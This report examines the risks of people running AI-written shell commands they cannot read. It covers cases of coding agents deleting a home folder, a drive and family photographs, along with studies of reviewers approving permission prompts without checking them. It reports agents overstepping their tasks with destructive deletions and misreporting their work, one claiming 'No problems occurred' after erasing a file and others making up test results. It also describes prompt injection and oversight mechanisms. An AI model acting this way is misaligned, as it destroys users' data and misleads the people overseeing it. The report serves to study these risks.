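# Running AI-suggested commands and code without being able to read them

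## What happens when someone runs a command they cannot read

AI systems write commands, scripts and installation instructions for people who have never learned to program. A chatbot such as ChatGPT only writes the text, and the person copies and runs it. An AI agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands and changes files itself. Either way, a command or script can run without anyone having understood it.

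The people most exposed are ordinary users, meaning people without professional software training who cannot tell from a command's text what it will do. Some only want to repair something on their own machine. Others make software by "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in February 2025 for describing a program to an AI and accepting the code with little or no reading. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes professional developers, who use agents inside their editors and terminals, from non-programmers, who build whole applications by conversation on platforms such as Bolt and Replit. A developer may be able to check what the AI produced, but a non-programmer may struggle to see that anything is wrong.

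Even experienced users often paste commands from a guide instead of memorizing them, according to *Why use the terminal?*, a help page for Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system. But they can usually read the line before they press Enter.

### The parts of a command

A shell command is a line of text that makes the computer act immediately. The user types or pastes it into a terminal, a text window such as Terminal on a Mac or PowerShell on Windows. A program called the shell runs inside that window, carries out the command and prints any result.

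Most commands begin with the name of a program. Options that change how the program works may follow, often written as a hyphen and a letter or two. The targets, which programmers call arguments, come next and are the files or folders the program acts on. Spaces separate the parts, so a space can change the meaning. Ubuntu's *The Linux command line for beginners* gives a harmless example, in which anyone who tries to make a folder named "another folder" without quotation marks gets two folders, "another" and "folder". The same slip is serious with the deletion program, where one stray space turns a command to delete every file whose name starts with "t" into one that deletes everything in the folder.

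Looking up each word does not fully solve the problem either. A command that does not give a full file path acts in the shell's current folder, so the same line can be safe in one folder and do serious damage in another.

A command also runs with all the rights of the person who enters it. By default, an Ubuntu user can change files only in their home folder. Changing files elsewhere takes administrator rights, which the user grants by adding `sudo` to the command and entering a password. This protects the operating system better than the user's own files, even though the operating system can be reinstalled and the documents and photographs in the home folder can't be replaced without a backup. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series from Docker, which sells protective software for agents, includes an October 2025 case in which the system blocked the deletion of its own files but all of the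 user's files were deleted.

Commands usually can't be undone. Deleting a file with the mouse normally moves it to a trash folder, where the user can recover it. The `rm` command skips the trash, and Ubuntu warns that it removes files irrevocably. But *RM(1)*, GNU's manual for the usual Linux version of `rm`, says that someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents. Other commands can destroy data without deleting a file. If a user sends a command's output to an existing file with `>`, the shell empties the file first without asking.

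The screen may not show what a command did. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and the shell just shows a new line for the next command. Emptying an important file can therefore look the same on screen as renaming it.

### The home-folder deletion of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 a user of Claude Code described a disaster on the discussion site Reddit, under the title *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user had set the agent to clean up packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, in an old project. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2025) republished the command that had done the damage, together with the explanation that Claude gave after examining the log. From left to right, the command consisted of these pieces:

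| Piece | Part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` | program | removes files |
| `-rf` | two options joined together | "r" extends the removal to folders and everything inside them; "f" suppresses requests for confirmation |
| `tests/`, `patches/`, `plan/` | targets | three folders belonging to the project |
| `~/` | target | the user's entire home folder |

Without the last piece, this is an ordinary cleanup command. The tilde is shorthand for the home folder. The shell replaces it with the folder's full address before `rm` starts, and `rm` then treats that address like any other target. By default `rm` will not delete folders, but the "r" option allows it to. According to *RM(1)*, a manual for the kind of `rm` found on Macs, the "f" option removes files without asking for confirmation, whatever their permissions. The Linux version will not delete the root folder by default, which contains the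 whole file system, but GNU's documentation lists no such protection for a home folder.

According to Claude's diagnosis, the deleted files included the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, application data, and the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Claude Code's login details were also deleted. Docker says recovery was impossible because the Mac's drive had already cleared the freed space, but in the original post the user was still trying to find out whether the loss was reversible. Docker also prints a request to clean up unused test files, patches and plans, which is a reconstruction because the user mentioned only packages. Nobody has established why the agent added the tilde. One of Docker's guesses is that the training data included sample commands with the same characters in the same position.

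Someone with an old code project and a command-line agent is probably a programmer, so this case is weak evidence of how often this happens to ordinary users. But it is good evidence that a very small difference in text can make a routine command disastrous. A programmer who read the line slowly would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake, while an ordinary user would see nothing unusual about the last two characters.

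### Why chatbots answer with commands

Chatbots often answer everyday computer problems with a command to paste, even though many of these problems can be solved from a menu. Howard Oakley, who writes about the inner workings of Macs, criticized this habit in *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* (The Eclectic Light Company, March 2026). He says a human adviser will usually send someone with a disk problem to the First Aid button in the Disk Utility app, while a chatbot suggests the equivalent terminal command. He thinks this is because language models work in words, while the use of menus and buttons is awkward to describe in words and is increasingly shown in videos.

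Oakley did not test this explanation, but it fits what other writers say about their own work. Ubuntu tells beginners that online instructions often favor commands over a graphical interface. *Why You Shouldn't Be Scared of the Terminal on Linux*, an older article from the computer-help site How-To Geek, admits that the site constantly uses commands in its Linux instructions, even though most settings people want are in ordinary control panels. Models that learned from such text would plausibly pick up the preference for commands.

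There are also good reasons to use commands. A command is short and exact, and it can be copied without error. Ubuntu recommends learning commands because most of them stay the same across versions of Linux, while menus differ. A command also leaves a precise record. Claude could identify the tilde that caused the damage in the December case because the log contained the full line. A series of mouse clicks would have been much harder to reconstruct.

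These advantages matter little if the command does not do what the chatbot said it would. Oakley worked through five procedures that ChatGPT had offered for finding out whether a Mac had ever detected malware. None of them did what ChatGPT had claimed. All five were terminal commands, although two of the tasks were easy to do without a terminal.

One command searched the past 365 days of the system log for signs that the Mac had removed malware, and ChatGPT added that if nothing appeared, no malware had been removed in the last year. But the log covers far less than a year. When Oakley checked on 10 March, even the Mac with the longest records had full entries only from 6 March. Another command was supposed to confirm that the malware definitions were up to date, but it listed only names, with no dates or version numbers. On an older Mac, the list ran to 6,528 lines.

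This is one expert's check of one exchange, so it cannot give an error rate for chatbots in general. The log search damages nothing, but the type of error still matters because an ordinary user who ran the search would see an empty result and conclude that the Mac was clean.

The Eclectic Light Company also complains that chatbots seldom explain a command unless asked, so the person learns nothing from using it, and that commands often lack the safeguards developers build into apps. Oakley argues that people who are constantly given commands learn to paste them without thinking, which makes them easier to defraud. This fear is reasonable, but Oakley offers no measurement of the effect.

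### Error and manipulation

The malware check and the home-folder deletion were both AI errors, and nobody meant any harm. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that accepts plain-language requests, gives two reasons to expect such errors. Plain language is more ambiguous than code, so the AI may misunderstand the request. Even when the request is clear, a language model can do something nobody intended, even corrupting or deleting the user's data.

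A command can also be harmful because someone has deliberately shaped what the AI says or what the user finds. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into material the AI will read, such as a web page or a file, to "override or manipulate" its instructions, as Anthropic defines the technique. The AI then follows the attacker's instructions while appearing to follow the user's. Other frauds target the user directly. ClickFix, for instance, persuades people to paste and run a harmful command by presenting it as a fix or a security check.

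An ordinary user can't tell from looking at a command whether it contains a mistake or an attack. Users tend to notice a mistaken deletion afterwards because files are missing, but an attacker who wants passwords has good reason to make the command appear to have worked. Asking the AI to explain the command may reveal a mistake, but the explanation is much less reassuring if hidden text is already steering the AI's answers.

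### Three ways the command gets run

AI-written code reaches the computer by one of three routes, and the user sees something different on each. The oldest is pasting. The user sees the command in a chat window, perhaps with an explanation, pastes it into a terminal, and then sees whatever the terminal prints. Nothing happens until the user pastes the command, so the user has time to stop. However, the chatbot can't control which folder the shell is in at that point.

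On the second route, an agent proposes the command and the user approves it in a permission prompt. An example prompt in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell), followed by a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The question "Do you want to proceed?" appears below the command. The user can answer yes, answer yes and stop further prompts for similar commands, switch to a mode with fewer prompts, or refuse.

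On the third route, the agent runs the command without asking the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes two main ways Claude Code does this. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, makes most of the user's decisions about which actions to allow or block. The user sees the mode's name in a status bar and gets a notification if the classifier blocks something. Current versions start in auto mode by default when a person uses the agent in a terminal. Bypass mode removes the classifier too, and Anthropic tells people to use it only in isolated environments.

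These routes correspond roughly to three of the six levels of autonomy in the survey by Jha and colleagues. At level 1, the person decides whether to copy each fragment of code. At level 3, the agent runs commands and the person approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person reviews only the finished result. Jha and colleagues treat level 3 as a turning point for security because a flaw can now affect the machine directly. The levels describe a way of working, so one agent can move between them when its user changes a setting.

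The user who posted on Reddit about the December deletion did not say whether the agent had asked for approval. When current versions of Claude Code recognize an attempt to delete the home folder, they show a prompt or refuse, even in bypass mode unless the user has turned that protection off. Anthropic cautions that this check can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox.

A sandbox limits which files and connections a program can reach. This limits the damage a command can do once it runs, whereas a permission prompt affects whether it runs at all. In Docker's sandbox, the tilde refers to the project's folder and the real home folder is out of reach, so the user would have lost only the project to the December command. Anthropic's sandbox also leaves the agent's working folder at risk.

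Without a sandbox, safety depends heavily on the person approving the commands. Anthropic makes users responsible for checking that commands are safe before approving them. An ordinary user cannot judge this from the command's text and has to rely on the description, which may state the purpose correctly even when the command contains a mistake. Clicking "Yes" then means trusting the agent, and users are likely to pay less attention to each further prompt, which researchers call approval fatigue.

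## How often people approve commands without checking them

The most direct measurement of how closely people read permission prompts comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the starting setting for Claude Code on most paid plans. The article announcing the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

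### The planted command

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

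Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted 800 cases in which only auto mode caught the danger and six in which only the testers did. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
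| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, they stopped six, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. People might read commands more carefully if they saw only the few a classifier was unsure about, but the experiment did not test this.

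The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused also fell as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, though, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, before they had much reason to be tired of prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop from 17% to 5% either. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. If hasty testers clicked through more prompts than careful ones, they would be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50, and some of the drop would reflect their haste rather than how long they had been working.

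A small laboratory study suggests that attention can fade much faster than this. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent, whose code sometimes contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one where the checks had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a single task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that people relax after one good result, though the numbers are tiny and the tasks involved code, not commands.

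### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports the decision announced in the same article. The company does not list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Someone who refuses many commands will catch more threats without being any better at recognizing them, so the catch rate alone doesn't fully measure skill.

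The testers worked in a borrowed environment with none of their own files at stake, so they had less reason to read a deletion command than someone whose laptop holds their photographs. They were also paid, and may have wanted to finish the job. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful, and the testers still approved the command about six times out of seven. It is hard to say which of these effects was larger.

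It is also not entirely clear who the testers were. The article's text calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes, calls them "paid developers". Either way, they were paid to do coding work. Willison found it entirely believable that auto mode does better than asking people to approve actions all day, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

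The exact figure of 13.6% probably doesn't apply far beyond this experiment, but the comparison with auto mode is more likely to hold. The testers would have matched auto mode only if nearly 800 more of them had refused the command. Having their own files at stake would have to change people's behavior enormously to cause that many more refusals.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% in March 2026. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

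The approval rate alone can't show how often people approve commands without checking them, because most commands are safe. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never looks will approve all of them, so their rates are almost impossible to tell apart. The actual rate of 97% is lower than either, presumably because people also reject harmless commands they don't want.

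The planted command avoids this problem because the right answer is known in advance. Anyone who approved it either did not read it or did not recognize what it would do. The experiment can't distinguish between those two failures, but it does show that people often clicked "Yes" without successfully checking the command.

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. This makes it less likely that users approve commands just because they are agreeable and trust the agent with everything.

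But this doesn't mean they should reject more commands. A plan describes what the agent would build, and a user can dislike it for many reasons unrelated to safety. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes. They have much less to dislike in a command that runs a set of tests. The 39% is therefore good evidence that people read plans, but it is only weak evidence that they approve commands without reading them.

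The approval rate also leaves out people who no longer see prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules were broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node. Anthropic considers the second kind essentially equivalent to the first, because an interpreter carries out whatever code it receives.

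The wording doesn't make clear whether those two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half of the command-line users had given the agent something close to blanket permission; otherwise, about a quarter had. Either share is large, given that the safeguard is supposed to have a person check the agent's commands before they run.

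Another figure is harder to interpret. 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this combines people who switched off every check with people who got tired of approving the same harmless test. Even bypass mode can be sensible inside a sandbox, and Anthropic does not report how many bypass sessions ran in one.

### Watching in place of approving

People can supervise an agent without reading every approval prompt, by watching what it does and stopping it when something looks wrong. There is evidence that programmers do this, particularly with commands. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with an agent, found that they stopped it early 61% of the time when its response included terminal commands, compared with 21% for other responses. The agent also ran terminal commands in response to 10% of the developers' prompts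 that had not asked for any.

People seem to change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent approve its own actions more often but also interrupted it more often. Automatic approval can therefore increase even as users pay closer attention to the work as a whole.

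Interrupting works well when an agent has misunderstood the task and is slowly building the wrong thing, but a single destructive command may finish before anyone can intervene. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

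### A game with many more threats

A 2026 browser game gives a rough idea of how well people spot threats when, unlike Anthropic's testers, they are looking for them. The player supervises an AI coding agent and approves or denies its commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of more than 40,000 runs, with 409,000 decisions.

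The average player missed about a third of the threats, though the rate depended heavily on the kind of threat. Players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as those that delete everything on the disk. They approved 23.8% of those that made lasting changes to the system's settings, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, typically to read a file of credentials.

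This order makes sense because a destructive command usually contains something that programmers have learned to fear, while a command that reads credentials can differ from one that displays a harmless text file only in the file's name. The commands players missed most often looked even more ordinary because they ran a harmful script stored in the project under a familiar name. The game printed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt, but players still approved the most frequently missed of these commands 64.7% of the time. They approved the three commands of this type in 52.5% of cases overall, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

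Players also refused many safe commands. They blocked 45% of the requests to clear a folder of build output, a routine step before rebuilding a program. That command starts with the same `rm -rf` as the one that destroyed the home folder in December 2025, and many players apparently reacted to those letters without considering the rest of the command. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

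The game's author says it is not an academic study. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than people would encounter at work, and the time pressure was artificial. Many players probably came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where the game attracted attention. One person could also play many times, so the 40,000 runs may have come from fewer than 40,000 people.

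Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while the players missed about a third, even though they were racing a clock. The commands and the people differed, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the warning, but the most likely explanation is that the players expected threats and the testers did not. If so, the game mostly measures whether people can recognize a dangerous command when they are looking for one, while Anthropic's experiment mostly measures whether they look.

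Closer attention would help a good deal against obviously destructive commands, but less against commands that steal passwords. The players who spotted a file of credentials had to know that the file existed and what programmers keep in it, and attention won't give an ordinary user that knowledge.

### How practitioners say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read agents' requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some probably read carefully on some occasions and skim on others.

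A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests again and again. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool that is meant to be faster. An interviewee with three hours left before a deadline read nothing and shipped the result once it worked. That was more a choice about how to use limited time than fatigue, and a less tiring prompt would not necessarily have changed it.

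Practitioners use rules of thumb to decide which requests to check closely, based on the kind of action and whether it fits the job. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only actions. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator rights. Some also consider whether they can undo the damage. One interviewee relies on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code.

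These rules are sensible for a programmer and save a lot of reading. But the rule that reading files is safe fails against the kind of threat that players of the game missed most, since stealing a password begins with reading a file. In the same survey, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but it is hard to notice in the middle of other work that approving a particular request would give that access.

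Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did this for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. These figures describe habits rather than errors, and the researchers note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

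More surprisingly, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the rest was 67%, too small a difference to be meaningful in a sample of this size. People who review code carefully may be less careful with commands because they can still read the code afterwards, but they have to judge a command before it takes effect.

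Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Heavy use may seem to explain this, since heavy users probably hear more such stories and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show which came first or whether warnings make people careless. It does suggest that publicity about accidents isn't enough to make people read prompts.

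These figures are all self-reported. A third of respondents admitted to becoming less careful, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. They recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be overrepresented. Nearly half of practitioners said they read prompts carefully, but in Anthropic's experiment fewer than one in seven testers caught a planted command. The two groups are different, but some people who believe they read prompts probably mostly glance at them.

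Even careful reading may not be enough when the prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes the weakness to automatic approval in 80 of those reports. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show the code inside. Because the reports cover only cases where harm occurred, they can't show how often approval leads to harm. They do show that some users whose agents had approval never saw the request, and that others saw it but couldn't have known it was harmful.

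### The missing figures for ordinary users

Nearly all of these numbers come from people who work with software. The testers did paid coding work, the two surveys recruited developers and other practitioners, and the game probably attracted programmers.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people and tried to infer each person's occupation from the content of the session. Software and computing jobs formed the largest group, but many users worked in business and finance, design and media, management or science. The users who approve 97% of prompts therefore certainly include people from outside software. However, Anthropic does not break down the approval rate by occupation, and occupation is a poor guide to who can read a command, since plenty of scientists can and some managers used to be programmers.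 Users made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, including which commands to run, and the agent made the rest.

A few experiments tested people more like ordinary users, though none involved shell commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Participants who were asked to approve or deny every action, each described in plain language, allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task they had set. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales staff plain explanations of data analyses done by an AI. The participants knew that the AI often made mistakes and could earn a bonus for finding them, but they still missed flaws serious enough to lead to a bad business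 decision. The study had only 10 people in its first round and 18 in its second, too few to provide a reliable rate.

In the laboratory study of hidden errors, Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and beginners 16.7%. There were only six beginners, and even they could write simple scripts, which makes them more skilled than most people who ask a chatbot to repair their computer. Participants rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the error.

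Pasting from a chatbot into a terminal is the oldest way to run AI-suggested commands, but there appear to be no published figures on how many ordinary users do it, how often they understand a command before running it, or how often they decide not to run it. Part of the reason is that the company behind a chatbot can see the command its model wrote, but not whether the user ran it, unless the user returns to the conversation with the result.

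The figures for programmers may not hold for people who can't read code. Someone who pastes a command once a month doesn't face a stream of prompts to grow tired of, and opening a terminal and pasting a line takes more deliberate effort than clicking "Yes". Unfamiliarity might also make some people more cautious. But the testers who met the dangerous command early in their sessions were not very tired, and about five in six of them still approved it. They were doing coding work and had at least some chance of recognizing what was wrong. Ordinary users who stop to read the command are much less able to judge it, so it would be surprising if they did much better.

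## Personal files deleted by AI-written commands

In late November 2025 a coding agent erased an entire drive on a Greek photographer's computer. Ten weeks later another agent deleted 15 years of a family's photographs while tidying a desktop. Both owners recovered most of their files, but only because copies survived where the agents had not reached. Neither case appears to have been publicly investigated. The details come from what the users posted or told reporters, and from explanations the agents wrote afterwards.

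### The photographer's drive

The photographer, who is also a graphic designer, gave his account in The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) and asked to be named only as Tassos M. He is close to an ordinary user, since he said he was not a developer and knew only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages used to build web pages. He was building a program to sort his pictures into folders by the ratings he gave them. He was using Antigravity, a coding agent Google had launched nine days before the accident and advertised to both professionals and hobbyists "vibe-coding in their spare time".

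Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* recounts the steps he described on Reddit. While fixing a problem in the app, he needed to empty its server's cache, a store of temporary files that a program can normally rebuild, before restarting the server. He asked the agent to empty the cache. He was using Turbo mode, which let Antigravity run commands without asking for his approval.

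According to *Incident 1433* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public collection of reports about harm from AI, the agent then ran `rmdir`, the Windows command for removing folders, on the D: drive itself. The command's two options worked like "r" and "f" in the December 2025 home-folder deletion. The files did not go to the Recycle Bin.

Tassos M asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete everything on the drive. It replied that he had not, and that its command "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive", meaning the top level that contains every folder. The cause is less certain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists the case among other accidents and attributes it to a bug in handling the quotation marks around the folder's address. Google said only that it was investigating.

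He could not recover the deleted files, but he said most of them were already backed up on another drive. He accepted some of the blame for trusting the tool and put the rest on its makers for "designing a system with zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". He also pointed out that nothing in the setup had suggested a backup or an isolated environment. According to a How-To Geek article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, he also said that Antigravity never asked him for access to the whole drive.

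A permission prompt would have given him one chance to stop the command. Most Windows users know what D: is, so this target was easier to understand than the tilde in the December case. But the cache he wanted to empty may well have been on the same drive, in which case the correct command would have contained "D:" too. Someone expecting a cache to be deleted could easily have mistaken the whole line for the cache's location.

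### The family photographs

Anthropic released Cowork, a version of its coding agent for office work, in January 2026. The user gives it access to a folder, and it plans and carries out the task itself (Axios, *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, 2026). One advertised use is almost exactly the job that went wrong. In *Organize files across your desktop*, Anthropic invites the user to "Grant Cowork access to your cluttered desktop and walk away."

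The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the accident to 7 February 2026. Nick Davidov, co-founder of a venture capital fund, was using Claude Cowork on his wife's computer. Some outlets call him a developer, so he may have been able to read commands. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* gives a full account of his posts on X. He asked Cowork to tidy the desktop. After starting, Cowork asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he gave it. Cowork then reported a mistake.

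The best evidence of what ran is a screenshot Davidov posted. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes Claude's explanation that its script "ran rm -rf on what it thought was a separate empty folder". It was actually the existing "photos" folder, which held everything Davidov's wife had taken on her camera in 15 years, including pictures of their children, friends' weddings and family trips.

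In Davidov's summary, Cowork tried to rename a folder and deleted it by accident. Both versions could be true, but neither explains how the agent mistook a full folder for an empty one. Macs by default treat "Photos" and "photos" as the same name, so a script that creates one and deletes the other would be working on a single folder. This may be what happened, but nobody has confirmed it.

His approval was reasonable, since Office programs leave behind temporary files that few people would want to keep. The permission he described did not mention photographs or an empty folder. It is unclear whether Cowork treated his "yes" as covering later deletions or whether the script ran without any check.

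He then looked for the photographs in four places. They were not in the trash, because the agent had deleted them through the terminal. They were not in iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, because it had already copied the new arrangement of files from the computer. His wife did not use Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, and disk recovery software found nothing. (NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Time Machine failed, but in Davidov's own words she didn't have it.)

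Apple's support staff finally pointed him to a feature that can restore files for up to 30 days after they disappear from iCloud Drive. *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* (Bennett, 2026) reports that he recovered almost 27,000 files this way. NDTV puts the loss at more than 15,000 photographs, which may be a narrower count.

Anthropic had warned at Cowork's launch that the agent could take "potentially destructive actions", ITPro reported. The company urged people to keep separate backups and perhaps to limit the tool to one folder. That advice is hard to reconcile with an invitation to let the agent work on a desktop unattended.

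Anthropic promises in its current guidance, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, that Cowork will ask before it permanently deletes any file, but this promise does not cover "computer use", in which Claude operates the mouse and keyboard. Users who choose to skip all approvals have no check on the agent's actions. Anthropic also tells people that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should watch for unexpected behavior. Watching can come too late, as in Davidov's case, where the folder was already gone by the time there was anything unexpected to see.

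### A study of 290 public reports

Shawn Zhong of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Of these, 205 were posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 agents, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61).

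The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They sorted the remaining reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to hurt anyone. They first read 100 reports themselves to define categories of causes and consequences. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The paper doesn't report how often the agent agreed with them on the first 100.

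Figures on consequences come from the 207 incidents and attacks, and each leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | 44% wrote over or corrupted files, 39% deleted them, 17% leaked secrets |
| Where was the harm? | 42% involved harm outside the project folder |
| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognized the harm and apologized, 11% gave a false account |
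| When did the user notice? | 83% immediately, 10% later, 8% never |
| Could the user recover? | 40% lost some or all of the data for good, 29% needed substantial effort, 31% recovered easily |

The harm outside the project folder was split fairly evenly between system files, the user's own files, and secrets such as passwords. Zhong and colleagues note that agents often have good reason to use files outside that folder, because programs keep their settings elsewhere and people work across several folders at once. Confining an agent to one folder would prevent many accidents but also block some legitimate work.

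Davidov's agent admitted the damage immediately, but in most of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it showed no sign of having noticed any. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Others made up test results or recovery steps. Asking the agent whether everything went well is therefore a poor check, especially for someone who has no other way to find out.

The study examines the causes of all 290 reports and divides responsibility among three parties. The model, which writes the commands, contributed to 168. Most often it took the wrong action, for example by deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them, or by deleting a whole project when told to remove only the files it had created. In 56 reports it failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, which a better model might not do. In other cases a long session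 had pushed the instruction out of the text the model was working from, so even a better model couldn't have followed it. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports.

The software around the model, which runs its commands and determines when to ask the user, contributed to 218 reports. Its protections often covered only the agent's built-in file-editing tools, so the agent could make the same changes with a shell command. Sandboxes blocked ordinary work, which led people to switch them off. The third party is the user, whose review fell short in the 105 reports already mentioned.

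These counts overlap, and they do not show that the surrounding software causes most accidents. The 290 include the 83 weaknesses, many of which are complaints that an agent kept asking for permission the user had already given. Such complaints count as faults in the software even though no file was harmed.

Public reports can't show how often harm occurs, because people don't post about the sessions that went well. Claude Code may have 97 reports because it is popular or because its users report faults on a public page. The reports probably overrepresent dramatic losses and underrepresent damage that users didn't notice. Security researchers reported the cases that affected users never discovered, which typically involved stolen credentials.

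The collection also has smaller flaws. It seems to list the Antigravity accident twice, once from the Reddit post and once from an article about it, and it omits Davidov's case, which falls within the period. Most of the reports come from GitHub, so they mainly describe programmers. The 40% figure probably doesn't apply directly to ordinary users, who are less likely to keep old versions of their work with Git but may have more of their files in cloud storage.

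Still, the reports show that the two news stories were not isolated. One user lost years of teaching materials during a folder reorganization. In another case, an agent deleted personal photographs over two days, although its instructions restricted it to the project folder. In a third, Cowork copied 110 legal documents stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty placeholders because the contents had not been downloaded.

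### Why a command does not show its effect

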